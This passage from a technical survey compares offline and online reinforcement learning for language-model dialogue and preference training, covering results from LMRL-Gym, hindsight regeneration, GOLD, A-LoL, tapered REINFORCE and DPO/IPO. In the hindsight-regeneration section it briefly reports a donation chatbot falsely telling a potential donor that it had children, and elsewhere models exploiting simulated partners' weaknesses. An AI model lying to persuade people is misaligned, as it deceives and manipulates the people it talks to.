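PPO's largest advantage was in chess endgames, where it won 88% of games and the method using return estimates won 69%. The researchers also trained an imitation model on the games PPO had played during training. Even when trained only on games from the last ten rounds, this model won 41%, so access to PPO's data did not explain PPO's success. They did not report results for ILQL or return estimates trained on the same games, which would have shown how much of the difference came from using the rewards.

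Return estimates beat both ILQL and PPO in all three dialogue tasks, and filtered imitation also beat both in Car Dealer. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that ILQL's recursion is harder to train on complex language. The settings may also have contributed, because the multiplier λ in the dialogue tasks was 16 for return estimates but only 4 for ILQL, which had done better in Visual Dialogue at higher multipliers.

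The results are weak evidence that a fixed log is better than a live partner. The researchers limited PPO to fewer than 100,000 samples, and in the maze its performance sometimes rose and then collapsed. A longer, more stable run might have changed the ranking. The partners' origin also mattered. GPT-4, given only instructions and a few examples, scored 95.7 in Twenty Questions and 92.3 in Guess My City, higher than any trained model. Abdulhai and colleagues think this is probably because GPT-3.5 had written the conversations used to train these partners.

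### Rewriting weak turns in hindsight

An offline algorithm can combine good moves from different conversations, but a log of unsuccessful conversations may contain few good moves to combine. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, used language models to add some:

1. GPT-3.5 reads a finished dialogue, identifies three places where the agent could have done better, and writes a replacement for each. The program picks one at random.
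2. A model fine-tuned on the recorded dialogues continues from the replacement to the end, writing both sides.
3. A language model assigns the new dialogue a reward, using recorded dialogues and their rewards as examples.
4. ILQL trains on the original and regenerated dialogues together, five times as much data as in the original log.

In one recorded dialogue, a charity worker told a potential donor that any amount would help. GPT-3.5 suggested proposing a first donation of $1 and explaining what that dollar could buy. Seeing the whole dialogue makes such advice easier to give, because the donor's later objections show what the worker should have addressed.

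The regenerated dialogues cover more of what the agent might say, but the other person's reactions are only predictions. Prompted language models tended to simulate people who were too agreeable, so Hong and colleagues used a model fine-tuned on real dialogues. They trained a second model on the quarter of dialogues with the lowest rewards and occasionally used it to simulate a reluctant person.

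The experiments applied the method to 1,017 dialogues in which one person asked another to donate up to $2 to Save the Children, and to 1,053 emotional-support dialogues. Fifteen people tested the chatbots on each task, and those in the donation task could keep whatever they didn't give.

| Chatbot | Average donation from people | Average donation from simulated donors |
|---|---|---|
| ILQL on original and regenerated dialogues | $0.57 | $0.85 |
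| ILQL on dialogues invented from scratch | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| Supervised training on the best regenerated dialogues | $0.35 | $0.51 |
| Supervised training on the best recorded dialogues | $0.31 | $0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 prompted with a list of strategies | $0.51 | $0.40 |

In conversations with people, the chatbot trained with hindsight regeneration raised on average only 5 cents more than the one trained on dialogues invented from scratch. Donations varied so much that, even with 45 conversations per chatbot, the standard error of this difference would be about 14 cents. The 26-cent advantage over supervised training on recorded dialogues is more convincing.

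With simulated donors, the 21-cent advantage over invented dialogues comes from 400 conversations per chatbot and is far too large to be chance. But GPT-3.5 both played these donors and suggested the improvements in the training data. Hong and colleagues attribute the larger difference in simulation to its higher share of unfriendly and sceptical donors. This is plausible, especially since GPT-3.5's own chatbot did poorly with such donors, but the test with people is too small to confirm it.

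In the emotional-support task, users' negative feelings fell by 1.7 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.4 for the best alternative. Users also found the chatbot more helpful (4.2 against 3.4), though no more comforting than the one trained on invented dialogues.

Neither results table includes ILQL trained on the recorded dialogues alone, so the experiments cannot show how much the regenerated dialogues added to offline reinforcement learning. The method also does not directly reward honesty, and in one published dialogue the chatbot told a potential donor that it had children.

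### Testing simulated partners against people

A simulated partner gives a model an environment to interact with, but the partner may have weaknesses that real people don't. In one dialogue from the LMRL-Gym log, a car buyer insists on a limit of $10,000 and then pays $15,000 after the seller does little but repeat the price. A dealer trained with return estimates later kept refusing to give a discount until a simulated buyer with a $70,000 budget paid $75,000, though a real buyer might have left.

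Abdulhai and colleagues had 16 people rate how natural some of the conversations sounded. About 59% of the ratings for conversations with the return-estimate model were neutral or better, compared with 56% for GPT-written conversations. The ratings measure how natural the wording is, but not whether the simulated partners make the same decisions as people. The researchers intended the benchmark for comparing algorithms and did not claim that it measures skill at talking to people.

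Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested that difference directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant with online reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, and the other was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat, a large log of chatbot conversations. Language models scored each finished conversation, so training used fresh samples but no live partner.

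In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% (± 4.2 points) of comparisons with the untrained assistant, although its rewards had risen during training. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% (± 3.8). Both win rates were higher on an automatic benchmark, at 55.4% and 68.4%. Using a larger simulator clearly improved training only when the simulator was fine-tuned.

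These results support Hong and colleagues' decision to fine-tune the model that simulated people's replies. They also show that a conversation log without ratings can still be used to teach a model how users behave. However, the study covered general assistance, where the user's and assistant's goals mostly align. A negotiation simulator also has to predict when a person will refuse.

Evidence from real negotiations comes from Alibaba's travel company Fliggy. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, trained a model to call hotel managers and ask for lower prices. The model wrote fresh replies during training, and a reward model, a language-model judge and fixed rules scored them. The reward model learned from 6,632 preference examples. When the deployed system made mistakes, staff could revise the judge's instructions or add rules, then continue training.

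In a trial covering 9,653 real conversations, the model reached agreement on 25.3% of price requests, compared with 19.3% for the existing system. Hotels also responded to its opening more often (58.9% against 46.7%). The trial shows that a model trained without a live partner can negotiate successfully with people. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, because the existing system was a different kind of dialogue system, not an imitation-trained version of the same language model.

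## Selecting, conditioning on and weighting logged replies

Negotiation requires planning several turns ahead, but many systems only need to produce one good reply, such as a suggested answer that customer-service staff can send with a click. For these tasks, developers can often skip Q-values and slightly modify supervised training. They can train on the best logged replies, tell the model how good each reply was, or give some replies more weight than others.

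### Suggesting replies to customer-service staff

In *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared these options on three collections of conversations. ABCD has over 10,000 retail customer-service conversations, MultiWOZ 2.2 has over 10,000 about services such as hotels and trains, and TaskMaster-3 has 23,789 about cinema tickets.

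The researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with 82 million parameters to imitate the staff's replies. This imitation policy then wrote five replies at each point in the conversations. The log consisted of these replies and the human ones, and offline training drew no further samples. A reply earned a reward of 1 if its BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close its meaning was to the human reply's, was high enough, and 0 otherwise. The reward stands in for a click by a member of staff, but no person judged the logged replies.

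Filtered fine-tuning continued training the model on only the replies with a reward of 1. Reward-conditioned generation used every reply but added a marker for its reward to the input. When generating new replies, the model always receives the marker for a reward of 1. The table shows how often each model's replies met the similarity threshold after training on 80% of the log.

| Training | ABCD | MultiWOZ | TaskMaster-3 |
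|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation of human replies | 27.6% | 13.0% | 44.6% |
| Further training on all logged replies | 28.5% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| Further training on the best replies | 30.7% | 17.9% | 45.3% |
| Reward-conditioned generation | 32.1% | 17.1% | 46.0% |

Filtering gives modest gains, and on MultiWOZ about two thirds of the gain came from training for longer on the whole log. When the filter kept only the human replies, the result was similar to that of plain imitation. The model therefore benefited from learning which of its own phrasings were acceptable.

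Conditioning had a clearer advantage over filtering with less data. With 20% of the log, it scored about two points higher on ABCD and MultiWOZ, probably because filtering discards much of an already small dataset. On TaskMaster-3, both methods did worse than plain imitation with the same amount of data.

Five people rated replies to 100 ABCD contexts on scales from 1 to 3. Plain imitation scored 1.98 for similarity to the human reply, filtering 2.27 and conditioning 2.36. Their scores for relevance to the conversation were 2.62, 2.78 and 2.85, respectively. Filtering and conditioning both scored significantly higher than plain imitation, but Sodhi and colleagues did not report a test of the difference between them. In one example, a customer had already said they didn't have their account ID. Plain imitation and filtering still produced replies requesting it, but conditioning did not.

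ILQL chose only among replies that the imitation policy had written. On ABCD, its choices met the threshold 28.5% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the filtered model and 25.7% for the conditioned model. On TaskMaster-3, the conditioned model did slightly better than ILQL (44.2% against 43.9%). ILQL's ability to join parts of different conversations was of little use here because each task ended after one reply.

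Online PPO scored below the reward-conditioned model on all three datasets. On ABCD it reached 27.4%, slightly below plain imitation, although the paper's text describes PPO as better than imitation. Fresh samples did help when the researchers repeatedly collected new replies from the reward-conditioned model and retrained it. By the fifth pass, the model had overtaken its offline version.

### One loss, several weights

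Filtering is a special case of weighted imitation, which multiplies the log-likelihood of each logged reply by a weight:

L(π) = − Σ w(x, y) · ln π(y | x)

Plain imitation sets every weight to 1. Filtering sets the weight to 1 for good replies and 0 for the rest. Another option is to use the reward as the weight.

Weighted imitation is connected to reinforcement learning through the importance-weighted estimate of expected reward. This estimate is the average of (π/μ) · r over the log, where π is the new policy, μ is the logging policy and r is the reward. Because u ≥ 1 + ln u for any positive u, replacing π/μ with 1 + ln(π/μ) gives a lower bound on expected reward, provided that no reward is negative. Training can change only one part of this bound, the average of r · ln π, which is the weighted imitation objective. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives this proof for filtered data.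 The bound is exact when the two policies match and loosens as they diverge. A ratio of 2 is replaced by 1.69, and a ratio of 10 by only 3.3.

Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is, and the log contains four replies, rated 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Using the average rating, 0.6, as the state value gives advantages of 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.4. Suppose also that the current model gives every token a probability of 0.3 in the first reply, 0.6 in the second, 0.9 in the third and 0.5 in the fourth. The table shows each reply's share of the total weight at the start of training.

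| Logged reply | Rating | Filter | Rating as weight | Exponential | GOLD | A-LoL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the parcel's location and delivery date | 1.0 | 50% | 42% | 70% | 24% | 67% |
| Sends a tracking link | 0.8 | 50% | 33% | 26% | 39% | 33% |
| Asks the customer to wait | 0.4 | 0% | 17% | 3% | 29% | 0% |
| Only apologises | 0.2 | 0% | 8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) uses the exponential weight exp(advantage/β). Snell and colleagues compared the same weight, written with λ in place of 1/β, with ILQL's decoding. Here β is 0.2; a very large β brings back plain imitation. The weights stay fixed in the first three methods, so the shares are also the probabilities that a perfectly flexible model would eventually give the four replies.

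GOLD multiplies the reward by the model's current probability for each token. The best reply gets less weight than the request to wait because the model assigns its wording a low probability. A-LoL drops replies with negative advantages and multiplies the other advantages by a limited importance weight, which equals 1 at the start. Its published algorithm also samples replies in proportion to their advantage, so the advantage counts twice and the split in this example would actually be 80% to 20%.

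Reward-conditioned generation trains on all four replies with equal weight, but adds a reward label to each input. If the first two replies are labeled "good" and the others "bad", a perfect model given the "good" label would produce each of the first two equally often, just as it would after filtering. Any advantage over filtering has to come from what the model learns from the bad replies, such as facts about parcels or the difference between a helpful answer and an evasive one.

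### GOLD: more weight on likely words

Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, designed GOLD for human-written examples without ratings. It starts from the policy gradient, which tells a reinforcement-learning algorithm how to change a policy to earn more reward. The importance weights in that gradient require the probability that a person would have written each example, which nobody knows. Pang and He treat that probability as the same for every example, leaving only the model's own probability:

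w = π(token | text so far) × estimated reward to come

GOLD estimates the reward with a model trained by plain imitation. A word gets a higher reward if that model assigns high probability to it and the next few words. GOLD therefore concentrates on examples the model can learn easily and gives little weight to unusual ones, which may be errors.

GOLD raised BLEU from 14.23 to 16.10 on the task of writing questions about a passage. A version that treated all examples as equally good reached 14.96, so the model's own probabilities accounted for about two fifths of the gain and the estimated rewards for the rest. The gain was smaller with BART, a stronger pretrained model (20.68 to 21.98). People preferred GOLD's questions in 38% of 200 comparisons and those from plain imitation in 28.5%, and the rest were ties.

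GOLD's output is more reliable but less varied. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns text a lower probability, rose from 29 to 158 on the human questions because GOLD had made many acceptable questions very improbable. Its output also depended less on how words were chosen. When each word was sampled from the 20 most likely, BLEU was 15.4 for GOLD and 10.1 for plain imitation. This trade-off suits machine translation, but Pang and He warn that in open-ended chat GOLD could settle on one common reply.

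Weighting has returned in training for reasoning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a method called DFT, which uses no reward and multiplies each token's log-likelihood by the model's own probability for that token. It also describes a method that uses importance weights between 0.2 and 1.8 to tighten the lower bound on expected reward.

### A-LoL compared with preference training and PPO

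Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, introduced A-LoL, short for Advantage-Leftover Lunch. Its weight for a whole reply is

w = max(advantage, 0) × clip(π/π₀, 0.1, 1.9)

where π₀ is the imitation policy and the clip keeps the ratio between 0.1 and 1.9. The imitation policy takes the place of the unknown logging policy, on the grounds that it learned from the same replies. To calculate the advantages, a small network estimates the average reward that the imitation policy would earn on each prompt.

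The main test of A-LoL used 143,000 conversations with an assistant, each ending in a pair of replies that people had compared. A reward model trained on human preferences scored the preferred replies, and A-LoL discarded about a third of them because their advantages were negative. It used no new labels and drew new samples only to train its value network on 280 validation prompts. A second, larger reward model scored the results. Every method started from the same 7-billion-parameter imitation policy.

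| Method | Average reward | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 44.7 | 51.1 |
| Plain imitation of preferred replies | 51.9 | 43.3 |
| Reward as weight | 54.8 | 42.7 |
| GOLD's weight with the reward model's scores | 54.5 | 44.2 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 | 42.3 |
| A-LoL with a ratio for each token | 57.6 | 40.1 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 58.6 | 66.7 |
| Online PPO | 48.0 | 16.9 |

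More than half of A-LoL's gain over the starting policy came from plain imitation of the preferred replies. The importance weight made little difference, since a version without it scored 56.4.

DPO trains on both replies in each pair, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. It earned the highest reward, but its replies were much longer and less varied, and its results differed more between runs. People also compared the models' replies with the preferred replies in the dataset. On helpfulness, A-LoL won 53.5% of comparisons and lost 30.7%, while DPO won 47.8% and lost 42.8%. On safety, A-LoL with a ratio for each token won 63.3%, DPO 53.5% and standard A-LoL 46.7%. Baheti and colleagues conclude that people found the A-LoL models the safest and most helpful, but there were fewer than 50 safety comparisons per method, and the differences from DPO could be due to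 chance.

PPO took about six times as long as the offline methods and learned to give short, safe answers. It nearly matched A-LoL on prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, but did much worse on requests for help. The comparison partly favours the offline methods because they trained on replies written by a 52-billion-parameter model, while PPO trained on the 7-billion-parameter model's own replies. As with eBay's logged translations, much of the improvement came from copying a better system.

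Another experiment tested whether A-LoL can learn from a bad log. The researchers trained one set of models on 88,000 upvoted Reddit replies and another on 87,000 downvoted ones. The reward was the sum of five automatic scores for qualities such as fluency and safety, with a maximum of 5. A-LoL reached 3.15 with the upvoted replies, after discarding 36% of them, and 3.14 with the downvoted replies, after discarding 48%. The result shows that some downvoted replies are still useful for training, but also that users' votes had little influence once the automatic scores set the weights.

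### What positive weights cannot teach

If no weight is negative, training can only pull the model towards logged replies. Suppose the model in the parcel example often invents a delivery date, and the log contains no such reply, so no weight marks this as a mistake. The invented date becomes less likely only because probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of the logged replies lowers that of everything else. An excellent unlogged reply loses probability in the same way. The model may generalise from similar prompts, but this depends on the network, not on direct evidence about the unlogged replies.

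Filtering and A-LoL discard low-rated replies, which are the best evidence of what to avoid. Sodhi and colleagues point out that the discarded replies are often ones the imitation policy was likely to give.

### Why negative weights can destabilise training

Using the advantages as weights without removing the negative ones lets the training objective improve without limit. In the parcel example, the apology would have a weight of −0.4, so training would lower its probability p directly. The logarithm of p has no lower limit, and each tenfold cut in p, whether from 10% to 1% or from 1% to 0.1%, improves the objective by 0.92. The first cut brings nearly all the practical benefit, because only one reply in a hundred is then an apology.

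*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) explains why logged data make this worse. In online training, a reply that becomes rare drops out of the training data because the model stops writing it, but in a fixed log it comes back at full weight on every pass. Also, when rewards are negative, the lower bound from weighted imitation becomes an upper bound, and raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee any improvement in the expected reward.

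As with the eBay objectives, the freed probability may go to any other token. Suppose a model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one. After one large step, the probabilities are about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The disliked token lost less than one percentage point, but the most likely token gained ten, mostly taken from the two tokens that had received no feedback. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) shows mathematically that this happens because the update raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. If the most likely token is a poor one, the model becomes more confident in a mistake. Preference losses can have the same effect.

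Training on a good reply to the same prompt does not fully prevent this. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the two updates can cancel at the first token, but the cancellation weakens at later tokens, where the replies contain different text.

Measuring advantages from a lower baseline can limit the damage. Cao and colleagues show that lowering the baseline by δ has the same effect as adding plain imitation of the log with strength δ. In the parcel example, lowering the baseline from 0.6 to 0.4 changes the weights to 0.6, 0.4, 0 and −0.2. With a baseline of 0.2, no weight is negative and training is stable, but the model no longer learns from the apology.

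### Tapered off-policy REINFORCE

Le Roux and colleagues instead reduce a negative weight as the disliked reply becomes less likely. A reply with a positive reward keeps that reward as its weight. For a negative reward, the weight is

w = r × min(π(y | x) / μ(y | x), 1)

If the logging policy gave a bad reply 10% of the time and the new model gives it 1% of the time, the reply's weight falls to a tenth of its original value. This weighting puts an upper limit on the objective, so training cannot keep raising it indefinitely by making one bad reply less likely. Good replies keep their full weight even when the new model gives them a low probability, whereas ordinary importance weights would reduce it.

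The taper takes effect very early in long replies. If each token in a 100-token reply becomes 10% less likely, the ratio for the whole reply falls to about 0.00003, and the reply hardly affects training. Like any importance weighting, the method also requires the logging policy's probabilities.

In the experiments, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 school mathematics problems, and a program gave each solution a reward of 1 or −1 according to its final answer. Training then made one pass through these solutions without generating new ones. With untapered negative weights, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most solutions lacked an answer in the required form. DPO did better, and the tapered method did best. It also clearly beat training on only the correct solutions, so the wrong ones contained useful information.

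Accuracy was highest when correct solutions had only about 10–20% of the total weight. This weighting is the opposite of lowering the baseline, and it is practical only because the taper makes negative examples safe. Ordinary importance weights performed as well as the taper under the default settings. The taper did better when 60% of the solutions were wrong and the researchers relaxed a separate limit on the size of each update. Under those conditions, training with ordinary weights raised the share of invalid solutions from 12% to 31%.

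These logs were unusually favourable, because the model had written them itself and every probability was available. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does not need those probabilities. It gives each logged reply a finite target, which is the log-probability the reply would have under the best policy with a KL penalty. The target follows from the same equation that trajectory Bellman residual minimisation uses. Training lowers a bad reply's log-probability only until it reaches the target.

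The offline version used two correct solutions and one wrong one per problem, all from a larger model, and 24 solutions that the starting model wrote before training. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 38.3% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for offline DPO and 36.8% for plain imitation of the correct solutions.

### Gains and collapse with human-written programs

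Anand and colleagues saw code-writing models collapse when trained with signed weights on programs that people had submitted to coding contests. The log contained up to 20 Python submissions for each of 609 problems, along with their outcomes. A correct program scored 1, a wrong answer −0.1, a crash or timeout −0.5, and code that would not compile −1. Training compared programs in groups of four, and each group had at least one correct program and one that would not compile. It used no importance weights, fresh samples or fresh labels.

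The table shows the percentage of simple programming problems that each model solved on its first attempt. The researchers chose the learning rate for each model based on performance on the same benchmark, so the peak scores are somewhat inflated.

| Model | Before training | Peak | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0% | 48% | 2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 13% | 54% | 0% |
| Qwen 7B | 64% | 79% | 0% |
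| DeepSeek 1.3B | 56% | 57% | 57% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 3% | 34% | 11% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0% | 9% | 0% |

The largest gains may come more from learning the format than from programming better. In the published examples, the smallest Qwen model repeated the question and produced stray words before training, but wrote a working program afterward. Training it to imitate the correct submissions might have had the same effect, but the table compares each model only with its untrained version. Qwen 7B's rise from 64% to 79% is more impressive because that model could already write working programs.

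Anand and colleagues looked for the cause of the collapse by measuring how far each logged token's score fell below that of the model's highest-scoring token. The gap was close to zero at the start, so the human-written programs initially resembled what the models would write. During training, the gap usually grew fastest for bad programs, but it grew for correct ones too. This growth is consistent with negative weights pushing probability towards text outside the log. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found a similar warning sign in online training on old samples, where models suppressed low-reward replies too strongly before collapsing. Training on the code log without negative weights would have tested this explanation more directly.

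Stopping early preserves the gains, but the best stopping point ranged from the first pass to the fifth. New human submissions for the same problems also helped a little. In a separate run, the smallest Qwen model reached 42%. Training that model further on a new selection of programs raised its score to 46%, but after ten passes through the new programs it had fallen to 1%.

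## The same preference data with and without fresh samples

The comparisons of offline training with PPO described so far changed several things at once. In the A-LoL experiment, for example, the offline methods learned from a much larger model's replies, while PPO learned from the small model's own. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled comparison at Google DeepMind in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the same preference data, loss and starting policy for offline and online training, and varied only the source of the replies. Offline training used only the recorded pairs. Online training used fresh samples, judged by a model trained on the recorded pairs, so neither kind of training used new human labels.

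### Deriving DPO and IPO

The comparison needs a loss that works on any pair of replies, whoever wrote them. The best-known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers reply y_w to reply y_l depends on the difference between their rewards:

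P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

With rewards of 2 and 1, people would choose the better reply 73% of the time.

Online RLHF fits a reward model to such choices and then maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the imitation policy π₀. For any reward function, the best policy has an exact formula:

π_r(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

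Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · ln(π_r(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · ln Z(x)

Substituting this into the training objective gives β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π_r, so π_r is the best policy.

Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, which is far too many to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is the margin h, the amount by which training has raised the preferred reply's log-probability relative to the rejected one's:

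h = ln(π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)) − ln(π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x))

L_DPO = −ln σ(β · h)

Training on this loss requires no reward model or sampling. When training starts, h is 0, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693.

If the log always favours the same reply in a pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, however large β is. Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 partly because of this. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains, they were concerned that DPO could drift towards always giving the same reply. IPO gives the margin a target:

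L_IPO = (h − 1/(2β))²

Tang and colleagues used IPO with β usually at 0.1. The target is then 5, so training should multiply the preferred reply's odds against the rejected one by e⁵, or about 148. (Their paper prints the target as β/2, but it also describes a larger β as stronger regularisation, which fits only Azar and colleagues' formula.)

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that every pair has the same target, whether people were nearly indifferent or strongly preferred one reply. The target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that if π₀ favours the worse reply by more than the target, a policy can reach zero loss and still favour that reply. With 100-token replies and a target of 5, an average difference of 10% per token would be enough.

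### How Google DeepMind compared the two

Tang and colleagues used four public datasets of human comparisons. One compared summaries, two compared assistant replies for helpfulness or harmlessness, and the fourth came from Chat arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on the human preferences in each dataset, then used it to relabel all the pairs and judge the final policies. This gave them a "true" preference between any two new replies, which a fixed set of human judgements can't provide.

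The policies had 770 million parameters. They were first trained to imitate both replies in every pair, so the recorded replies resembled what they would generate. Offline training applied the IPO loss directly to the relabelled pairs. Online training first used those pairs to train a preference model of the same size. Then, at each of 4,000 steps, the current policy generated two replies to each of 32 prompts, the preference model picked the preferred one, and the IPO loss updated the policy.

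Each policy's score was the share of 2,048 prompts on which the large judge preferred its reply to that of a strong fixed opponent, which had been trained online with the same judge. The researchers compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy and did not try to equalise computing, although online training takes more of it. They tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline runs but only one configuration online, so tuning favoured the offline side.

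Under both online and offline training, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, because both optimized an imperfect proxy for the judge's preferences. At the same KL divergence from the starting point, online training was generally better, and its best score was higher on all four datasets. The lead was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two.

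In most reinforcement learning, an online agent has an obvious advantage because it receives real rewards for new actions. Here the preference model was trained only on the recorded pairs, so sampling produced more replies for it to score but added no information about what people like.

### Testing five explanations

An evolving policy produces a wider range of replies than a fixed dataset contains. To find out whether this variety explained the gap, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run and used the pairs for offline training. Training on them in their original order reproduces the online run, because the same starting policy and data lead to the same updates. The researchers then shuffled the pairs. The replies and labels were the same, but the results were hardly better than with the original offline data, except on Chat arena, where the results came close to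 online training. Light shuffling did no harm, so the samples can be slightly out of date.

To test whether the recorded replies were not good enough, the researchers had the finished online policies, which had very high win rates, write both replies for every prompt. The large judge then labelled the pairs. Offline training on these replies barely improved the starting policy.

This looks odd next to the eBay results, where copying a better system's translations helped more than anything else. A likely reason is that a preference loss teaches the difference between two replies, not what they have in common. If both summaries are accurate and concise, comparing them can't teach the policy to be accurate or concise. The result also contradicts the standard theory of IPO, which predicts an improvement on whatever policy generated the data. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails because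 it assumes this policy could have generated any reply.

Another possible explanation was that offline policies ranked replies poorly. A policy ranks a pair correctly if h is higher for the preferred reply. Offline policies ranked at most about 70% of the recorded pairs correctly, while the preference models reached 70–90% on their training data. But online policies, which produced the best replies, ranked less than half of the pairs correctly. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had little relation to the quality of the replies they produced.

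The preferred replies in the dataset became less likely in every run, with the largest drop in the offline runs, which may explain the difference in results. An offline policy can reduce the loss by making both replies less likely, as long as it lowers the probability of the rejected one more. The lost probability then moves to replies that nobody has compared. An online policy also moves away from the recorded replies, but the preference model keeps evaluating new samples from the current policy.

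To test whether pushing down rejected replies was the problem, the researchers dropped them and trained the model only to imitate the preferred ones. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets they reported, while on Chat arena offline training was as good or slightly better. This time, offline training on the shuffled online data matched online training. Having the right replies was therefore enough for imitation, and their order mattered only for the loss that also uses rejected replies. This is consistent with Le Roux and colleagues' argument that bad examples in a fixed log keep returning after the model has stopped producing them.

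Larger policies, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap but did not close it. On two of three datasets, the best results from shuffled online data came much closer to those of online training as the policies grew. Results from the original pairs improved more slowly relative to online training, and three model sizes are too few to tell whether they would ever match it.

### Data close to the starting policy

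Tang and colleagues also built datasets from policies at different stages of online training. Offline training worked best when at least one reply in each pair came from the starting policy. Pairing its replies with those of the online policy after 800 steps worked about as well as using the original pairs, and which was better depended on the dataset. Pairing replies from steps 800 and 4,000 worked much less well, although one policy was clearly better than the other. So neither high-quality replies nor a large difference in quality was enough for good offline results.

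An offline run on pairs close to the starting policy resembles the beginning of an online run, when the policy learns from its own typical replies. It can make one solid improvement, but the policy's replies then differ from those in the log, which stays fixed. When collecting preferences for offline training, it is therefore better to have people compare replies from the model to be trained than to reuse comparisons of much better models.

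### Replies that the preference loss ignores

The DPO and IPO losses depend only on the ratio between two logged replies. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that they therefore don't control how far each reply's own probability moves from π₀. Suppose there are three possible replies to a prompt. People preferred the first to the second, and the third never appeared in the log. With β at 1, these two policies have the same DPO loss:

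| Policy | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | DPO loss | KL from π₀ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy π₀ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.792 | 0.008 | 0.2 | 0.017 | 0.34 |
| Policy B | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.017 | 1.18 |

Policy A does what the developer wanted. Policy B has made the preferred reply five times less likely and nearly always gives a reply that nobody has judged. Both policies have the same loss because each makes the preferred reply about 100 times as likely as the rejected one.

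Sampling reveals the difference. About nine in ten samples from policy B are the third reply, and each adds ln(0.899/0.2), or 1.50, to the estimate of the KL divergence. An online run would penalize the policy for this drift. It would also score the third reply with the reward model, although that model was not trained on such a reply either and may score it inaccurately.

Policy B is consistent with the derivation of DPO, even though the derivation seemed to include a KL penalty. It is the best policy for a reward function that rates the third reply highest, and the log is consistent with that function. DPO is equivalent to online RLHF only if the implied reward is right for every reply, including those outside the log. Song and colleagues consider this condition unrealistic because supervised learning can at best be accurate on average over data like its training data.

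They prove how bad the result can be. If π₀ could never have written some reply, a DPO policy can fit the rewards of the logged replies almost perfectly and still have an infinite KL divergence. Online RLHF avoids this as long as the reward model's scores stay between −R and R. The trained policy must do at least as well on the objective as π₀, which pays no penalty. Its average reward can exceed that of π₀ by at most 2R, so its penalty can't be larger than that either:

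KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ 2R/β

With R at 1 and β at 0.1, the limit is 20 nats, which still allows a very large change. Because of this limit, the online guarantee requires the data to cover only the policies within that distance, while DPO's guarantee requires coverage of every policy that training might consider. The coverage constant multiplies the error in both guarantees, so the online guarantee is never worse and can be much better.

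If uncontrolled drift is part of the problem, fresh samples should help even when nobody scores them. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which trains on recorded pairs with the DPO loss and uses fresh samples only to measure and penalise KL divergence. The table shows results for summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from π₀ |
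|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

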